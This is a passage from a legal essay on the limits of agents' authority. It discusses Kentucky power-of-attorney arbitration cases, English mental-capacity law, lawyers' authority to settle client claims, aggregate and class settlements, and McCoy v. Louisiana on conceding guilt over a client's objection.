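The Kentucky Supreme Court had no such list when it interpreted powers of attorney in the 2010s. Abramson noted that the state's statute allowed durable powers but did not address what authority a principal could grant in them. The judges had to determine the agent's authority from the wording of each document.

Alma Duncan signed a general power of attorney in 1998 in favour of her daughter, Donna Ping. It authorised Ping to do "any, all, and every act and thing whatsoever requisite and necessary to be done". It then listed financial and medical powers, and stated that the document should be construed liberally and that the list did not limit the general power. In early 2006 Duncan broke her leg and then had a stroke. Ping moved her to a nursing home in Frankfort, where Ping signed a stack of papers from the admissions director without reading them. One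 was an agreement to send any future dispute to arbitration, and its heading stated that it was not a condition of admission. Duncan died about six months later, and Ping sued the home's owners for negligence on behalf of the estate.

The trial court let the lawsuit go ahead, the Court of Appeals sent it to arbitration, and the Kentucky Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeals in August 2012. Abramson read the general words together with the specific ones. The document was mainly about money and medical care, and even its broadest phrases covered only acts that were necessary or required. If those phrases gave Ping every possible power, the detailed list would have been pointless. Abramson also applied the Restatement's comment on collateral acts with serious legal consequences, and concluded that courts should not lightly infer authority to give up access to the courts.

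The arbitration agreement was optional, which mattered. Courts in Tennessee and Georgia had held that an agent with medical powers may accept arbitration when a nursing home requires it for admission, because the agent can't otherwise get the care. Courts in Maryland, Nebraska, Mississippi and Florida had refused to enforce optional agreements signed by such agents, although a New Mexico court had enforced one.

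The nursing home also argued that Ping had apparent authority. But the home had seen the same document as the court, so it could not reasonably believe that Duncan had given Ping more authority than the document did. Duncan herself was too ill on the day of admission to give the home any other impression.

The wrongful death claim would have stayed in court even if Ping had held full authority. In Kentucky that claim belongs to the surviving relatives, so neither Duncan nor an agent acting in her name could have signed it away.

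In *Ping*, the court interpreted one document. In 2015, in the Adams, Clark and Wellner cases, it went further and adopted what became known as the clear-statement rule. Venters required a "clear and convincing manifestation" that the principal meant to let the agent waive a jury trial.

The US Supreme Court struck this rule down in May 2017 because the Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract. The Court called this the "equal-treatment principle", as quoted in Hawkins (2017), a summary for a Wisconsin legal newspaper. A court may refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement obtained by fraud, since fraud undoes any contract, but it may not rely on a rule that applies only to arbitration.

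Kentucky's rule covered constitutional rights in general and did not mention arbitration, but federal law still overrode it. Justia's *Kindred Nursing Centers, L. P. v. Clark* (2017) explains that federal law also overrides state rules that covertly reach the same result by disfavouring contracts with the defining features of arbitration agreements, such as giving up a jury trial. Kagan pointed out that the Kentucky constitution also protects property and free speech, yet nobody was suggesting that an agent needs explicit permission to sell the principal's furniture or sign a confidentiality agreement.

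The families also argued that the federal Act governs whether courts enforce an agreement, while state law decides whether one exists, and that an agent without authority never makes one. The Court answered that the Act covers the making of arbitration agreements too, since otherwise states could easily undermine it, for example by ruling that nobody has the legal capacity to sign one. Justice Thomas dissented alone, on his long-held view that the Act does not apply in state courts. Mann, in *Justices rebuff Kentucky rule invalidating arbitration agreements signed under power of attorney*, saw the decision as a sign that the Court was as protective of arbitration as it had been before Justice Scalia's death.

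The ruling left the ordinary interpretation of documents to the states. In Wellner's case, the Kentucky court had refused to enforce the agreement both because the wording of the power of attorney didn't cover it and because the clear-statement rule forbade enforcement. When the case came back, the Kentucky judges had to decide whether the first reason was wholly independent of the second.

In November 2017 the Kentucky Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that its reading of Wellner's power of attorney was independent of the rule the US Supreme Court had rejected. Venters (2017), in *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner*, cited the court's reading of the Clark document as evidence of good faith, since a court hostile to arbitration would hardly have found Clark's general words broad enough to cover it. Wellner's document let his wife sue for what he was owed and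 make "contracts of every nature in relation to both real and personal property". As in Adams's case, the power to sue didn't cover the arbitration agreement, because no claim existed when she signed it. Venters held that the power to make contracts didn't cover it either, because the agreement related to Wellner's constitutional rights, which are not property.

Justice Hughes dissented. She had written the *Ping* opinion under her earlier name, Abramson, and she thought the majority was still treating arbitration as a special case. The majority accepted that Kentucky law counts a personal injury claim as property. The only purpose of an arbitration agreement is to settle how the parties will resolve such claims, so she thought it must relate to property. She also asked what agents should do about everyday contracts. A daughter who hires a builder to adapt her father's house, renews his insurance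 or opens a brokerage account for him will probably find an arbitration clause in the paperwork.

Hughes's argument about property is stronger than the majority's. The majority treated an injury claim, but not an agreement about how to pursue it, as property, which is a very fine distinction. *Ping* offered a sounder basis for the same result, a test of whether the act was collateral to the agent's task and had serious legal consequences. That test applies equally to an agent who pledges the principal's house as security for a debt, so it doesn't single out arbitration. It also answers most of Hughes's examples, since an arbitration clause in a building contract comes with work the principal needs, whereas the nursing home would have admitted Wellner without the separate agreement.

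The cases also show that a principal can predict little about how general wording will be read. Clark's "all matters" was enough, but Duncan's "every act" wasn't, even though Duncan also asked for a liberal reading. Few people signing either document would have guessed that the words "requisite and necessary" made the difference. According to Hughes, many lawyers now ask clients whether their agent may agree to arbitration and write the answer into the document.

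The uniform Act is more predictable, but it doesn't fully settle this point. Its general powers expressly include submitting an existing claim to arbitration or another alternative to court, and agreeing to contract terms that serve an authorised transaction. They do not mention a separate agreement about future claims. A state that filled this gap by adding arbitration to the § 201(a) list would probably face the same federal objection as Kentucky.

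### Powers that no wording can grant

Better wording would have solved the problem in all of these cases. But in England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 prevents some decisions from being delegated, however the document is worded. The Act governs the lasting power of attorney, the English equivalent of a durable power, which can cover property, or health and welfare.

Section 27 lists decisions that the Act does not permit anyone to make for a person who lacks capacity, including consent to marriage or a civil partnership, to sexual relations, and to the adoption of a child. Section 29 does the same for voting in an election for public office or in a referendum. An English judge can cite these sections, whereas Venters had to argue that no sensible reader would take a general power to include an arranged marriage or an adoption.

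These exclusions stop an attorney from supplying the missing consent, but the event can sometimes go ahead without it. Under separate legislation, a court can dispense with the consent of a parent who lacks capacity and approve an adoption. The court then takes responsibility for the decision and does not treat the parent as having agreed.

In English law, an attorney can't make a will for the donor, as the principal is called there. If someone has lost the capacity to make a will, the Court of Protection, which handles cases about people who lack capacity, can order one for them and authorise somebody to sign it. The court may not give this power to a deputy, the person it appoints to manage someone's affairs.

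Under section 12, unlike the American Act, an attorney for property needs no special words to give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, to people related to or connected with the donor, including the attorney. The attorney may also give to charities that the donor supported or might have been expected to support. Each gift must be reasonable in the circumstances, especially given the size of the donor's estate. The donor can narrow this authority but can't widen it, and larger gifts need the court's approval. In England, Ruth could therefore give Daniel his $50 birthday present, but Helen could not have authorised her in advance to give him half the estate. Under the American Act, Helen could have done so by raising the cap in her document.

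### How well agents know a principal's wishes

An express grant gives the agent power to act without showing what the principal would want. Under § 114 of the American Act, an agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as she actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. The document cannot remove this duty. NCCUSL put expectations first because it thought the principal's self-determination is better protected when the agent decides as the principal would have. The English Act uses best interests as the overall test, but requires the attorney to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

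Both approaches rely on relatives knowing what the principal wants, and the best-known evidence on whether they do comes from medicine. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs, each made up of a patient and the surrogate who would decide for that patient. In such studies, researchers ask a patient whether she would want a treatment in an imagined situation, such as resuscitation after a severe stroke. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer, and count how often the answers match.

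Surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

These figures don't apply directly to financial decisions. The scenarios were imaginary, many patients may never have thought about them, and Ruth may know much better whom Helen wants to provide for than whether Helen would accept a ventilator. Even so, the finding about prior discussion is a reason for agents to be wary of relying on remembered conversations. NCCUSL advises Helen to put her wishes in writing if they differ from what an outsider would think best for her. Its example is a principal who wants to invest in her agent's business. Without a written statement, the investment could look like a breach of the agent's duty of loyalty.

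## Getting a client's consent to settle

Ruth has to rely on a document because Helen can no longer answer questions. A lawyer's client usually can, so American lawyers' rules require the lawyer to put settlement offers to the client and wait for an answer. The principle is older than the rules, and Judge Stefan Underhill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, in *In re Grievance Proceeding* (2001), traced it to a 1901 Supreme Court decision. Parness and Bartlett, in *Unsettling Questions Regarding Lawyer Civil Claim Settlement Authority*, say it first appeared in the American Bar Association's model standards in 1969.

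### From the offer to the signature

The saleswoman's former employer has offered $140,000, open until this evening. Under Model Rule 1.4, her lawyer must promptly tell her about any decision that needs her informed consent, and explain enough for her to make it. He must tell her about the offer even if he thinks it is too low. In Virginia CLE's *Scope of Representation*, a Virginia ethics committee concluded that lawyers must pass on every offer, including those they consider bad for the client. The exception is when the client has already authorised the lawyer, expressly or by implication, to reject anything below a set figure.

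Next he advises her. Suppose his fee is a third of whatever she recovers, the case has cost $6,000 so far, and a trial would bring the costs to $20,000. Accepting the offer would leave her with about $87,000, and winning the full $200,000 would leave her with about $113,000. If she would owe nothing after losing, she would need a 77% chance of winning the full amount for a trial to match the offer on average. She might still prefer certain money to a gamble with a higher average, or she might care most about getting a public verdict. His advice can also cover morality. According to the University of Houston Law Center's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, the model code of 1969 encouraged lawyers to point out both what was legally permissible and what would be morally just.

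If the client says yes, her lawyer calls the employer's lawyer and accepts the offer. If she says no, he has to reject it, even if he is sure she is making a mistake. He may try to change her mind. If they disagree fundamentally, he may also ask to withdraw, but a week before trial the judge may refuse.

If the lawyer can't reach his client, he has to ask for more time or let the offer lapse. Parness and Bartlett describe a narrow exception in the American Law Institute's restatement of the law on lawyers, which applies when a law or court order requires an immediate decision and leaves no time to consult the client. The employer's deadline is neither a law nor a court order, so the exception doesn't apply. The State Bar of Michigan says that a lawyer whose client has disappeared should make reasonable efforts to find the client, but may not settle without the client's express consent.

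The lawyer also needs authority to make offers. If he proposes $170,000 without asking his client and the employer accepts, he has chosen the price of her claim. Alaska's rule, as the American Bar Association records it, gives the client the decision "whether to offer or accept a settlement". The current model rule covers both with the shorter phrase "whether to settle a matter". Alabama, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia have kept an older wording that mentions only accepting an offer, but it would be odd if a lawyer there could avoid asking his client by making the first offer himself.

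Some states require formalities as well as the client's consent. In Texas, an agreement about a pending lawsuit is enforceable only if it is in writing, signed and filed with the court, or if it is made in open court and entered in the record. If the saleswoman's case were in Texas, her lawyer could agree to a settlement by phone with her full consent and still not have an enforceable agreement.

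### Section 22 of the lawyers' Restatement

Section 22 of the American Law Institute's *The Law Governing Lawyers* (2000), a separate Restatement from the one on agency, reserves these decisions to the client:

- whether to settle a claim, and on what terms;
- how a criminal defendant should plead;
- whether a criminal defendant should waive a jury trial;
- whether a criminal defendant should testify;
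- whether to appeal, in a civil or a criminal case.

It also reserves "comparable" decisions, so its list is not exhaustive. The client may let the lawyer make any of these decisions, but only by validly authorising him to make "the particular decision". Parness and Bartlett quote that phrase from a 1998 draft, where the provision was section 33.

The section has two further parts. Under the first, a client can't authorise the lawyer to make a decision if other law requires the client to take part in it or approve it personally. The main example is criminal procedure, where a judge must be satisfied that a defendant who pleads guilty understands the plea.

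Civil law contains a few such requirements too. Under federal law, an employee who gives up an age-discrimination claim must do so knowingly and voluntarily. The agreement must be written so that he, or the average employee eligible for it, can understand it, and if he has already filed a charge or a lawsuit, he must have reasonable time to consider the settlement. Parness and Bartlett read this statute as implicitly limiting what his lawyer can settle alone. They also reported in 1999 that the Texas family code explicitly required both spouses, as well as the lawyers, to sign a mediated divorce settlement for it to become binding.

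Under the last part of section 22, the client may revoke the lawyer's authority over any of these decisions, whatever their contract provides. A principal can normally end an agent's authority, even in breach of contract. The rule for lawyers goes further, because a client can't give up the right to revoke.

A client often signs the lawyer's contract at their first meeting, before anyone has gathered the evidence or received an offer. If her authorisation to settle were irrevocable, her least informed decision would bind her for the rest of the case. She also couldn't withdraw it from a lawyer whose interests no longer matched hers. But she can revoke it only until the lawyer accepts an offer within his authority. That acceptance forms a contract with the other side, which she can't undo by changing her mind.

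### Can the client delegate the decision at all?

*Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, part of a treatise on Connecticut practice, advises that clients ordinarily may not delegate reserved decisions to their lawyers. A Nebraska ethics opinion reached a similar conclusion from the 1969 code, which described authority over these decisions as "exclusively that of the client". Parness and Bartlett add that the American Bar Association used very similar words for civil settlements and guilty pleas, which suggests that the client must make both decisions personally.

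Comment 3 to Rule 1.2 is hard to reconcile with that view. In the North Carolina State Bar's version, a client may authorise the lawyer at the outset "to take specific action on the client's behalf without further consultation". The lawyer may rely on that authorisation unless circumstances change materially, and the client may revoke it at any time. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015) includes nearly the same comment. Both the comment and section 22 therefore allow delegation, as long as it is specific and the client can revoke it.

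In one decision against delegation, a Connecticut grievance case, a client had signed a fee agreement that gave the lawyer complete discretion over settlement offers, including the right to reject any offer "for any reason whatsoever" without telling the client. Judge Underhill held that this violated Rule 1.2, which implicitly requires a lawyer to communicate every offer and let the client decide. He imposed no discipline, partly because the lawyer had not used that discretion. When an offer came, the lawyer passed it on to the client, who turned it down.

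Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Lawyer's Reversal of Fortune* describes *Amjadi v. Brown*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 2021. Sayedeh Amjadi had sued over a car accident. Her contract with her lawyers let them accept any offer they believed in good faith to be reasonable and in her best interest. She rejected an offer of $150,000. On the day of trial, her lawyers tried to withdraw, and the judge refused. They then met the defence lawyers privately, accepted the same $150,000, and signed for her over her objection. The appeal court reversed the dismissal of her case and referred all three lawyers to the State Bar.

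Amjadi's lawyers relied on California's version of comment 3. The court replied that the comment lets a client authorise a settlement in advance but doesn't let a lawyer settle over the client's objection at the time. Haight Brown & Bonesteel conclude that any blanket authorisation to accept "reasonable" offers is improper. The ruling may be narrower than that, since according to the ABA Journal's *Agreement giving lawyers 'sole discretion' to settle client's case violates ethics rules*, the clause was void to the extent that it let the lawyers accept an offer over Amjadi's objection. A client who signs such a clause and then stays silent would be a different case, though it would still be hard to call her authorisation specific.

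Connecticut does allow one kind of delegation. If an insurer must defend a policyholder and pay the claim, and it chooses to settle without asking the policyholder to contribute, the state's rule treats the policyholder as having consented. The policyholder can revoke that consent, subject to the terms of the policy. A driver with liability insurance may never hear the settlement figure and may not care, since the insurer pays all of it. The treatise that rejects delegation explains this rule as a concession to insurers' lawyers, who often had to file papers before they could find their clients.

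Advance authority is also useful when a client has many small claims. Ezel, a legal research service, summarises a 2002 California ethics opinion about a lawyer who collects unpaid medical bills for a 25% fee. Her client authorises her in writing to accept two-thirds or more of any claim. On a $900 bill, she can accept $600 without asking the client, keep $150 as her fee and send the client $450. The client has already decided how much of its money it will give up to be paid sooner.

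It is therefore wrong to say that American law never lets clients delegate the decision to settle, since a client can set a price in advance, though she can't permanently hand over her judgement. A lawyer drafting a contract is still safe to assume that clients can't delegate the decision.

### An offer of $85,000 and a promise of silence

A client who sets a minimum amount may still leave her lawyer unsure whether he can accept an offer. Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist, and she tells her lawyer in writing that he may accept "any settlement of at least $80,000". Three months later the delivery company offers $85,000, on condition that she never discuss the accident or the payment, and that she pay back $25,000 if she does. She and her lawyer have never talked about confidentiality.

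Taken literally, her words cover this offer, which is a settlement above $80,000. Her lawyer could add that defendants often ask for confidentiality, so a client who writes "any settlement" should expect it. If he calls her and the company withdraws the offer in the meantime, she may well ask why she gave him a figure.

But an agent has to read instructions as a reasonable person in his position would, and here she was telling him how much money she wanted for giving up her claim. Dropping the lawsuit and signing a release are incidental to that, because the company would hardly pay otherwise. A promise of silence is a further concession, and it lasts after the case is over. She may want to warn other cyclists about the company's drivers, or to tell her story at a council meeting about the junction. Section 22 reserves to the client the terms of a settlement as well as the choice to settle,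 so a figure covers only part of what she has to decide.

She could also lose part of the money. If she tells a friend about the payment and the company finds out, she keeps $60,000, which is $20,000 below the least she said she would accept.

The better reading is that her lawyer has to call her. He would have a stronger case for accepting without calling if she had settled similar claims on confidential terms before, or had told him she only wanted the money and never wanted to think about the accident again. Otherwise, he would be guessing about a term many people care about when he could ask her.

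An offer with no unusual terms can also fall outside the lawyer's authority. Suppose the company asks only for the usual release, but a month before the offer the client's surgeon told her that she needs a second operation. She chose $80,000 when she thought her knee had healed. The surgeon's news is a material change in circumstances, so under comment 3 the lawyer can no longer rely on that figure.

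She could have avoided most of this trouble by authorising her lawyer in advance to accept any offer of at least $80,000 whose only conditions were that she drop the lawsuit and release the claim. She would still be entitled to know what was going on. The older comment to Rule 1.4, which Underhill quoted, says that a client who has delegated authority "should be kept advised of the status of the matter".

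### Clauses that give the lawyer a veto

Some lawyers have tried the opposite arrangement, in which the client can't settle unless the lawyer agrees. The North Carolina State Bar's *Lawyer Approval of Settlement* (1993) rejected a clause that required both the client and the lawyer to agree to any settlement, because it would deprive the client of her exclusive authority to settle. Such clauses are void in California, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *What Not to Include in Fee Agreements*. Under a comment in the D.C. Bar's rules, lawyers may not ask a client to surrender "the right to settle litigation that the lawyer might wish to continue".

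Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have an understandable reason to want a veto over settlements, because they may spend two years and thousands of dollars on a case and then see the client accept an apology and no money. In 1985 the Connecticut Bar Association advised that a lawyer and client could agree to let the lawyer reject a settlement that satisfied the client but didn't provide for an acceptable fee. It withdrew that advice in 1997. Underhill thought lawyers should have stopped relying on it when Connecticut adopted the modern rules in 1986.

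The law firm Severson & Werson reports three objections that the California court raised in *Amjadi*. The objections apply both to Amjadi's clause, which let lawyers accept a settlement offer, and to a veto, which lets them refuse one.

First, the clause creates a conflict of interest as soon as lawyer and client disagree about an offer. This could easily happen in the saleswoman's case. Her lawyer would receive $46,667 from a $140,000 settlement, which is a third of it. Suppose she has a 90% chance of winning the full $200,000 at trial. A trial would then be worth $102,000 to her on average, almost $15,000 more than the offer. His average fee would rise by only about $13,300, or $67 an hour if the trial took him 200 hours. He might do better by settling and taking on another client, and a clause like Amjadi's would let him make that decision for her.

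The court's second objection was that the lawyer must reveal the fee contract to the other side to use the clause, which breaches the client's confidence. This is the weakest of the three objections, since a client could agree to the disclosure. The third was that a client may discharge her lawyer at any time, with or without a reason. A veto makes little sense alongside that right, because a client who wants to accept an offer could dismiss the lawyer and then settle.

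The client's right to discharge a lawyer comes from *Fracasse v. Brent* (1972), in which the California Supreme Court also gave the lawyer's fee some protection. A discharged lawyer can claim the reasonable value of the work, but one on a contingency fee has to wait until the client recovers something. This doesn't help a lawyer whose client settles for an apology and no money. It does separate the lawyer's interest in payment from control over the case, and the client would suffer more than the lawyer from losing that control.

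Lawyers may also want a veto for the sake of a cause. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 289* concerns an organisation that represents clients for free and wants to publicise its cases. Its contract committed clients to refuse any settlement that kept the result confidential or required them to give up court-awarded legal fees. A client who signs knows what the organisation wants, and she may not be able to get another lawyer. But if a defendant later offers her enough to pay off her debts in exchange for silence, her wish to settle will be as real as a paying client's.

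### One settlement for many clients

Conflicts multiply when one lawyer represents many people with similar claims. Suppose a hundred people used a defective heater and hired the same lawyer. The manufacturer offers $8 million to settle all the claims. If the lawyer recommends more for one client, he leaves less for the others, and he owes loyalty to each of them.

Under Model Rule 1.8(g), a lawyer may not take part in making such an aggregate settlement unless each client gives informed consent in a signed writing. Before they sign, the lawyer has to tell them about all the claims involved and how each person will share in the settlement. A client with a burned hand can then see what the clients with scarred faces will get. A committee of the State Bar of Michigan likewise required every plaintiff's consent, applying the ordinary rule that a lawyer can't settle a case without the client's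 express consent.

One client can block a settlement for everyone else. A manufacturer usually settles to end the litigation, and may refuse to pay anything if even a few claimants can still sue. If the last client refuses to sign, whether to demand extra money or because they sincerely think the offer is unfair, the other clients can lose the settlement.

Lawyers who represent a group have tried to avoid needing every client's consent to a settlement by having the clients agree at the start to accept a majority's decision. In *Tax Authority, Inc. v. Jackson Hewitt, Inc.* (2006), 154 franchisees of the tax-preparation company Jackson Hewitt had hired one lawyer to sue it, under contracts that let a weighted majority settle for all of them. The majority approved a settlement, but one franchisee, the Tax Authority, refused. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that Rule 1.8(g) forbids such advance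 consent, because each client has to know the terms before agreeing to them. But the court applied its ruling only to later cases, so the settlement still bound the Tax Authority.

The American Law Institute later proposed an alternative to the rule in its 2010 principles on aggregate litigation. Before receiving any offer, clients could agree in writing to be bound by the vote of a substantial majority, such as 75%. They could never give the lawyer the power to approve a settlement. If a settlement treated different categories of client significantly differently, each category would vote separately, and a court could examine whether the result was fair.

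Supporters argue that clients gain bargaining power by promising to act together. A person might sensibly give up a veto over her own claim if ninety-nine others give up theirs, because the defendant will pay more for a settlement that nobody can block. Forbidding that bargain to protect her autonomy takes away a choice she may want.

Critics reply that she can't give informed consent to terms that nobody has negotiated. They also worry that her own lawyer would be the one explaining the bargain to her. He earns more from a settlement that covers everybody, so he has a personal reason to recommend giving up the veto.

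A vote can also go badly for the people with the most to lose. Suppose eighty of the heater clients have minor burns worth $20,000 each, and twenty have severe injuries worth $400,000 each. Their claims total $9.6 million, so $8 million is a respectable offer. But if the settlement pays everyone an equal $80,000, the eighty get four times what their claims are worth and the twenty get a fifth. The eighty could approve it without any of the twenty's votes. The requirement of separate votes might not help, because an equal split doesn't distinguish between the categories. The twenty would have to persuade a court that the settlement was unfair.

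The proposal also conflicts with section 22, which the Institute had published ten years earlier. Under section 22, a client can always revoke the lawyer's authority to settle. An agreement to accept a majority vote is no use to the other clients if the losers can revoke it after the count. The Institute could fairly answer that the power to settle goes to the group rather than the lawyer, which reduces the danger that section 22 guards against. But the lawyer would still probably draft the agreement, negotiate the offer and advise everyone how to vote. Letting each client see the terms before agreeing to be bound protects clients better, even though some good settlements will fail as a result.

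### Class actions

Class actions settle almost entirely without individual consent. A few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, who may number in the millions. Most members have never spoken to the lawyers, and many don't know they have a claim, so nobody could collect all their signatures.

In a federal class action, a judge's approval replaces those signatures. Under Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge can approve a settlement that would bind the class only after holding a hearing and finding that it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers whether the plaintiffs and their lawyers represented the class adequately, whether they negotiated at arm's length, whether the payment is enough given the risks of trial, and whether the settlement treats members fairly relative to each other. Members can object. In most class actions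 for money, they can also opt out and keep their own claims, so a member who hears about the case in time has nearly the same power to refuse as an individual client.

In a class action, a judge can approve a settlement that some of the named plaintiffs oppose. The saleswoman's lawyer couldn't bind her to a fair offer she disliked, but a class member who misses the opt-out deadline can lose a claim she would never have settled for the approved amount. The judge decides whether the deal is good enough for people like her, without knowing what she would have chosen.

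Judges also have limited help in reviewing these settlements, because by the time of the hearing the lawyers on both sides want approval, and a class member with $30 at stake has little reason to hire a lawyer to object. The heater clients have much more at stake and a lawyer who can reach each of them, so replacing their consent with a judge's opinion is harder to justify.

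## When a defence lawyer may not concede guilt

A criminal defendant decides how to plead, much as a civil client decides whether to settle. Even after a client pleads not guilty, some lawyers facing hopeless evidence want to admit to the jury that the client did it, so that they keep their credibility for the argument about the sentence. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), six justices of the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer may not do this over the client's express objection, even to save the client's life.

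### Robert McCoy's trial

In May 2008 someone shot and killed the mother, stepfather and teenage son of Robert McCoy's estranged wife at a house in Bossier City, Louisiana. Moments before the shooting, McCoy's mother-in-law had screamed his first name on an emergency call. Police chased a man who fitted McCoy's description and was driving McCoy's car. The man abandoned the car with the mother-in-law's phone inside. A camera had filmed McCoy buying ammunition that day, and he had the murder weapon when police arrested him in Idaho.

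A grand jury indicted McCoy on three counts of first-degree murder, and the prosecutor sought the death penalty. McCoy pleaded not guilty. He insisted that he had been out of the state and corrupt police had killed the victims when a drug deal went wrong. He came to believe that his own lawyer and the judge had joined the plot. A court-appointed commission examined him and found him competent to stand trial.

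That lawyer was Larry English, whom McCoy's parents had hired. In a capital trial the jury first decides guilt and then the sentence, and English expected a death sentence unless he conceded at the first stage that McCoy had killed the victims. He planned to concede this and argue that McCoy's mental state had kept him from forming the intent required for first-degree murder. The jury could then convict McCoy of second-degree murder, which doesn't carry the death penalty.

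McCoy's lawyer, English, swore that he first told McCoy two weeks before the trial that he would concede guilt. McCoy was "furious" and told him not to. Two days before the trial, McCoy tried to dismiss English, who asked to leave the case if McCoy found another lawyer. The judge refused and told English that the trial decisions were the lawyer's to make.

In his opening statement, English told the jury, "My client committed three murders." Out of the jury's hearing, McCoy protested that English was selling him out, and the judge warned him against further outbursts. McCoy later testified to his alibi. English had conceded guilt to try to spare McCoy a death sentence, but the jury convicted McCoy on every count and returned three death verdicts.

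The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the convictions because English had reasonably believed that admitting guilt was McCoy's best chance of avoiding execution. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the state defended this before the US Supreme Court as a "narrow exception" for capital cases, allowing a lawyer to override the client if he thought it necessary to save the client's life.

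### The objective of the defence

Earlier cases had divided the decisions in a criminal defence between client and lawyer. Under *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the defendant has the final say on the plea and the three other criminal decisions listed in section 22 of the lawyers' Restatement. *Gonzalez v. United States* (2008) leaves the choice of objections, witnesses and arguments to the lawyer. The Congressional Research Service (2018) adds the choice of jurors and motions, and explains that a lawyer can make such tactical decisions without the client's advance knowledge or consent.

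Conceding guilt to the jury didn't clearly belong on either the client's list of decisions or the lawyer's. It isn't a plea, but it has more serious consequences than most choices of argument. Justice Ginsburg, who wrote the majority opinion, gave the decision to the client because it concerns "what the client's objectives in fact are" and not how best to achieve them. English wanted to keep McCoy alive, but McCoy might have cared more about not being known as the man who killed his family, or preferred a tiny chance of acquittal to a life in prison.

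She drew on *Faretta v. California* (1975), which recognised a defendant's right to refuse a lawyer and represent himself, even though he will probably do worse. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees the "assistance" of counsel, and the Court reasoned that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant". McCoy could have told the jury he was innocent if he had represented himself, so it would be odd if he lost control of that message by accepting a lawyer's help.

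Ginsburg also quoted Justice Scalia's agency argument from *Gonzalez*, that a lawyer who acts over the client's objection no longer has authority for that act. This is the ordinary rule that a principal can withdraw an agent's authority, applied here to a lawyer's statement to the jury.

The ruling didn't require English to argue an alibi he didn't believe. He could have said nothing about who fired the gun and focused on McCoy's mental state, while McCoy testified to his own account. Louisiana's court had worried that presenting the alibi would involve English in perjury. Ginsburg replied that English had no doubt that McCoy believed his own story, and that no ethical rule required a lawyer to announce his client's guilt.

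### A new trial without proof of harm

Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant who complains about his lawyer must normally show that the lawyer performed unreasonably and that this prejudiced the defence. McCoy would have struggled to show either. English's plan was reasonable, and the jury would probably have convicted McCoy whatever English said.

The Court held that *Strickland* didn't apply because the case was about McCoy's autonomy, not English's competence. It classed the violation as a structural error, which entitles a defendant to a new trial without proof of harm. Ginsburg reasoned that the right protects the defendant's own choice, so the violation was complete once the judge let English override McCoy's. She added that the effects were impossible to measure, because a lawyer's admission of guilt would almost certainly sway a jury.

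The second reason is weak here, given the phone call, the gun and the film, but the first is enough by itself. Lawyers are most tempted to concede guilt when the evidence is overwhelming, and in those cases almost no defendant could prove that the concession changed the verdict. If defendants had to prove that, lawyers could ignore the right in those same cases.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, thought the majority had decided a question the case didn't raise, because English never conceded that McCoy was guilty of the crime charged. First-degree murder required proof that McCoy killed the victims and that he intended to. English admitted the killing but argued strenuously that McCoy lacked the intent.

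Alito then compared two speeches. In one, the lawyer tells the jury that murder requires both a killing and an intent to kill, and that his client had no such intent. In the other, he makes the same argument but first admits that his client shot the victims. A jury would take much the same message from both. Yet McCoy's new lawyer accepted at oral argument that the first speech was proper, while the second would be grounds for overturning a conviction even if it had done no harm.

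Alito also doubted that courts could apply the new right consistently. He pointed out that lawyers choose "the basic line of defense" without the client's approval. Suppose a client is charged with possessing a gun after an earlier felony conviction. The prosecutor can prove several violent felonies but offers to settle for an agreement stating only that one exists. Alito asked whether the lawyer must let the jury hear about all of them if the client wants to dispute his record on frivolous grounds. He also asked whether a lawyer defending a murder charge may admit manslaughter, or even simple assault.

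One can take this argument further than Alito did. A client who wants his lawyer to accuse a detective of lying can say that exposing the detective is his objective. If the client's description of his goal determines which decisions belong to him, very few are left to the lawyer as tactical choices.

Ginsburg answered that McCoy and English disagreed about the purpose of the defence, not about whether to concede an element. For McCoy, the purpose was to maintain that he hadn't killed his family. This explains why the admission mattered so much to him, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Alito noticed that her opinion refers mostly to admitting "guilt" and occasionally to admitting criminal "acts". If the right covers only guilt of the crime charged, English arguably didn't violate it. If it covers acts, it extends to at least some elements, and the majority didn't explain which.

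Federal appeals courts have since applied the right to ordinary assault and threats charges, although Alito had compared it to "a rare plant that blooms every decade or so" and found it hard to imagine outside death-penalty cases. He did foresee that the question about elements might come up more often.

### Conceding an element or a lesser crime

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, took the narrower view in *United States v. Rosemond* (2020). James Rosemond was on trial for murder-for-hire. According to JD Supra's summary, his lawyer admitted, over his objection, that Rosemond had hired people to shoot the victim, but argued that the government hadn't proved he wanted the victim dead. The court found no violation, because the lawyer had conceded one element of the crime while maintaining that Rosemond was not guilty as charged. In January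 2021, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Rosemond v. United States*.

But English also conceded the act, contested the intent and denied that his client was guilty as charged. He invited a conviction for second-degree murder, which could distinguish the cases. Even so, the two clients' objections were very similar: McCoy objected to the statement that he had killed his family, and Rosemond to the statement that he had ordered a shooting.

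The Ninth Circuit reached a different result in *Mason v. Macomber* (August 2026). Nathan Mason had fired a gun during a fight with two neighbours in California. He testified that he had been drinking but was "fine", and that he shot into the air to scare them off after they attacked him. His lawyer told the jury that Mason had been too drunk to intend any criminal threats, and cited his reckless shooting as evidence of how drunk he was.

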